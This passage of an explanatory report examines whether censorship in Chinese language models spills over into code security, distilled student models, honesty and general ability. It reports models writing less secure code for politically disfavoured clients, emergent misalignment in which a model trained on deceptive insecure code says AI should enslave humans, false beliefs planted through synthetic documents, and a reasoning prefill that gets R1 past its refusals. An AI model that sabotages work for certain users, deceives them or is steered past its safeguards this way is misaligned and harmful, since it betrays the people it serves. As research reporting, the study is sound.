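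All three companies have a stake in the subject. CrowdStrike sells security software, and Hirundo publishes a "Westernized" Qwen3-Coder as the remedy for the flaw it reported. Booz Allen works for the US government, and its report calls for the government and American AI companies to cooperate more closely to promote American models. As of 1 November 2026, nobody appeared to have independently replicated Hirundo's measurements.

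### Explanations that need no intent

None of the three tests shows that a developer planted the flaws. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this made its work worse in general.

A simpler explanation is that the model is reproducing patterns in its training text. Volunteers often build the websites of small advocacy groups, and a model that has learned this may write simpler and less careful code for such a client. Software for a government agency might instead have more features, and therefore more places for a flaw. CrowdStrike and Hirundo both used a football fan club as a neutral client, which controls for small size but not for political activity. A better control for the Hong Kong group would be a similar group in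 a country that has no dispute with China.

Censorship is an especially poor explanation for the results for American clients. A Chinese developer has no obvious reason to filter out ordinary text about US defence contractors, and the rules don't require models to refuse to help them. A model could still have absorbed hostility towards such companies from state media, but that would be an effect of the information environment rather than of censorship.

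Hirundo's strongest argument is that none of the three code gaps remained statistically significant after it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The removal reduced the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda from 46.6 to 4.0 percent on Hirundo's own 500-question political test. This suggests that the alignment and the code gaps are connected, but a gap that is significant in one model and not in another doesn't by itself show that the two models differ. In another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the type of organisation now mattered more than the country. It acknowledges that its study can't establish whether anyone created the gaps on purpose.

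### Models trained on a Chinese model's answers

Developers often train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a process called distillation. If the new model picked up the stronger model's restrictions along with its skills, a Chinese rule could affect American products whose developers never saw the filtered corpus.

In the summer of 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an American model (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*). The company then asked both models 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. For example, it paired the killings of June 1989 with those in Gwangju, South Korea, and the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the one in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s. A model that is equally cautious about all atrocities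 should score the same on both questions in a pair.

Four language models from four American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more censorship. These are the averages for the 76 pairs on political subjects:

| Model | Chinese subject | Matching subject | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untouched | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
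| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The student, GPT-OSS, learned finance from DeepSeek without picking up any measurable censorship. It also stayed close to the untouched model on the other 76 pairs, which covered economic events such as a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan province. The controls are good. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by CTGT's co-founder as cgorlla, reports that CTGT ran the teacher's weights itself and that the judges' scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (*r* = 0.948).

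However, the test was easy to pass. The training data contained no material on sensitive Chinese subjects and, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of that post, consisted of only 220 prompts. The result was also predictable from earlier research. In Anthropic's published experiments on "subliminal learning", a model that preferred owls generated strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred only when both models started from the same base model, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS have different base models.

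The finding therefore doesn't rule out inheritance within one family of models. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), Konig, Kazmi and colleagues altered the behaviour of a Llama and a Qwen teacher by varying amounts and trained students only on harmless data. Repeating that experiment with a politically restricted teacher would show how much of the restriction passes to the student when the data never mentions politics.

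Press reports disagreed about what CTGT had found. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported the finding correctly and noted that the study covered one pair of models. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, cited the same study as evidence that a student model can inherit Chinese censorship, although the student in the study had inherited none.

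Larger distillations have also transferred little censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored and gave them to six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on roughly 800,000 of R1's samples. The smaller models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the prompts. R1's rate is 100 percent because the researchers kept only prompts that it censored, but this selection effect can't account for a drop that large. Earlier work cited by Qiu and colleagues found much more censorship in these distilled models, so the choice of prompts and the definition of censorship probably affect the results a good deal.

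The low rates are hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's explanation of the code flaws. CrowdStrike found that the distilled version of R1 built on Llama 70B was often even more biased in its code than R1. Yet that model censored only 0.15 percent of the prompts in the test by Naseh and colleagues. If political training caused the flaws, they must have survived distillation even though it removed almost all of the visible censorship.

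Censorship transfers easily to another model when the training answers contain it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the mixture. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten examples that all ended in the same refusal, the censorship rate was 98.5 percent, compared with 82 percent for ten of R1's usual answers.

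As the researchers added more Taiwan examples, the student model also censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese subjects. It more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without first writing out its reasoning. R1 skips its reasoning when it censors, and the student seems to have copied that habit. The answers weren't necessarily wrong, but this is the most direct demonstration that a political restriction can change behaviour on unrelated subjects. The effect came from post-training rather than a data filter.

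### Training on falsehoods

Experiments outside politics show that spillover can be much more serious. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the apparent deception mattered more than the code.

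CrowdStrike cites this research, but Betley and colleagues trained a model on bad code and got bad behaviour elsewhere, whereas CrowdStrike suggests that political training led to bad code. Nobody has shown that ordinary political censorship has such an effect. Training a chatbot to give users false accounts of history does resemble the experiment in that the assistant misleads the person it is supposed to help.

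Synthetic documents are a closer match for state-written text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, had a language model write many varied documents that took a false claim for granted, then trained another model on them. The trained model usually treated the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that models trained this way often used the false claim in reasoning several steps removed from it and kept to it when challenged, although claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were more fragile.

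A false belief of this kind leads to errors on logically related questions. A model that believes no one died in a crackdown may also underestimate how many people the hospitals treated, or doubt a witness who is telling the truth about something else. The model is then wrong on more subjects but still honest in the narrow sense that it says what it believes. These errors also differ from the general loss of truthfulness that the truthful-persona hypothesis would allow.

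These experiments only partly resemble a data filter, because they all add text at the end of training, while a filter removes text before training begins. Betley and colleagues' examples also taught the model how an assistant behaves, which most pretraining documents don't do. The synthetic documents come closest to a case where a filter has removed one account of an event and state media supply hundreds of consistent copies of the other. Even then, the damage may not spread far beyond the restricted topic, because Waight and colleagues found that training on Chinese state news changed answers about other countries much less than answers about China.

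### General ability in 2026

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek and other Chinese companies built models that compete internationally, even though many observers in 2023, when Baidu introduced Ernie Bot, had expected censorship to hold Chinese models back. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. The consultancy Gartner judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro set a new standard for open-weight models in knowledge and reasoning, though it trailed closed American models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

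With answers limited to 8,000 tokens in CTGT's finance test, Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K3 solved 81.93 percent of the problems and the American open model Inkling solved 65.13 percent. Most of that difference came from the limit. Kimi K3 finished 90.76 percent of its answers within the limit and Inkling finished 71.01 percent, so each was right on about nine in ten of the problems it finished. Kimi K3 shows no sign of a deficit in numerical reasoning.

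Comparisons between countries can't isolate the effect of censorship on ability, just as they can't isolate its effect on honesty. American companies have more and better chips, which could explain their lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the White House and leading American laboratories accuse Chinese companies of training on the answers of American models. If the companies did this, those answers could have made up for knowledge that a filter removed and so hidden the filter's effect.

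Effects on hallucination are harder to judge than effects on mathematics. The closest evidence comes from the *MSQA* benchmark, where Chinese models were more overconfident than American ones on questions about particular cultures. Many differences in training could explain that gap, and ordinary accuracy scores don't measure overconfidence.

### Restricted and unrestricted versions of one model

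Comparing two versions of the same model removes most of these differences. Naseh and colleagues measured general ability in their Taiwan experiment, with these results:

| Test | No censored examples | 30 censored examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| MATH 500, mathematics problems | 84.6% | 81.2% |

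Two scores rose and one fell, all by amounts small enough to be chance. On MATH 500, every version with censored examples scored between 1.8 and 4.6 points below the version without any. But the drop was about as large with one censored example as with 30, which suggests that the version without any happened to score unusually well. A model can therefore learn to censor nearly every question about Taiwan with little or no loss of measured ability.

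Removing restrictions has little effect on test performance outside the restricted topics. Naseh and colleagues report that R1-1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek-R1, kept R1's benchmark performance after retraining on 40,000 prompts. Hirundo's modified Qwen3-Coder produced working apps about as often as the original on ten other programming tasks, and attackers could exploit a similar share of the apps.

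An uncensored model isn't necessarily more truthful. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer most of the censored prompts by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking". They then had GPT-4.1 compare these answers with those of R1-1776, and it rated the original model's answers more factually accurate in 58 percent of cases. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Interpretic AI's edited version of Qwen3.8-27B censored 4 of 113 sensitive questions, compared with 98 for the original, but the company warns that a substantive answer may still be incorrect.

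### Whether censorship has a general cost

These comparisons suggest that restrictions, at least those added in post-training, probably don't reduce general ability by much. They can't measure the effect of a data filter, because both versions of each model share the same pretraining and would share any damage from it. The evidence on filters comes from the smaller experiments on biology text and blocked websites, which removed about 8 percent of a corpus with no clear loss on general tests. A broad political filter that removed much more news and history could do more damage, but the strength of Chinese models suggests that any loss is modest or that developers can make up for it.

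A model can score well on benchmarks and still be damaged on subjects close to the restricted ones, because an average over many subjects can hide the damage. A mathematics or science test would not detect the refusals to write software for Falun Gong or the spread of damage from the subject of Taiwan to other Chinese subjects.

The claim that censorship makes a model less honest in general has much weaker support. Betley and colleagues' results make it plausible for a model trained to deceive users, but they give no reason to expect it from missing documents. None of the comparisons between restricted and unrestricted versions measured honesty on ordinary subjects. A researcher could test this in a small experiment by retraining Naseh and colleagues' small Qwen model with and without the 30 Taiwan examples, then checking whether the censored version lies more often about medicine or business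 when pressured.
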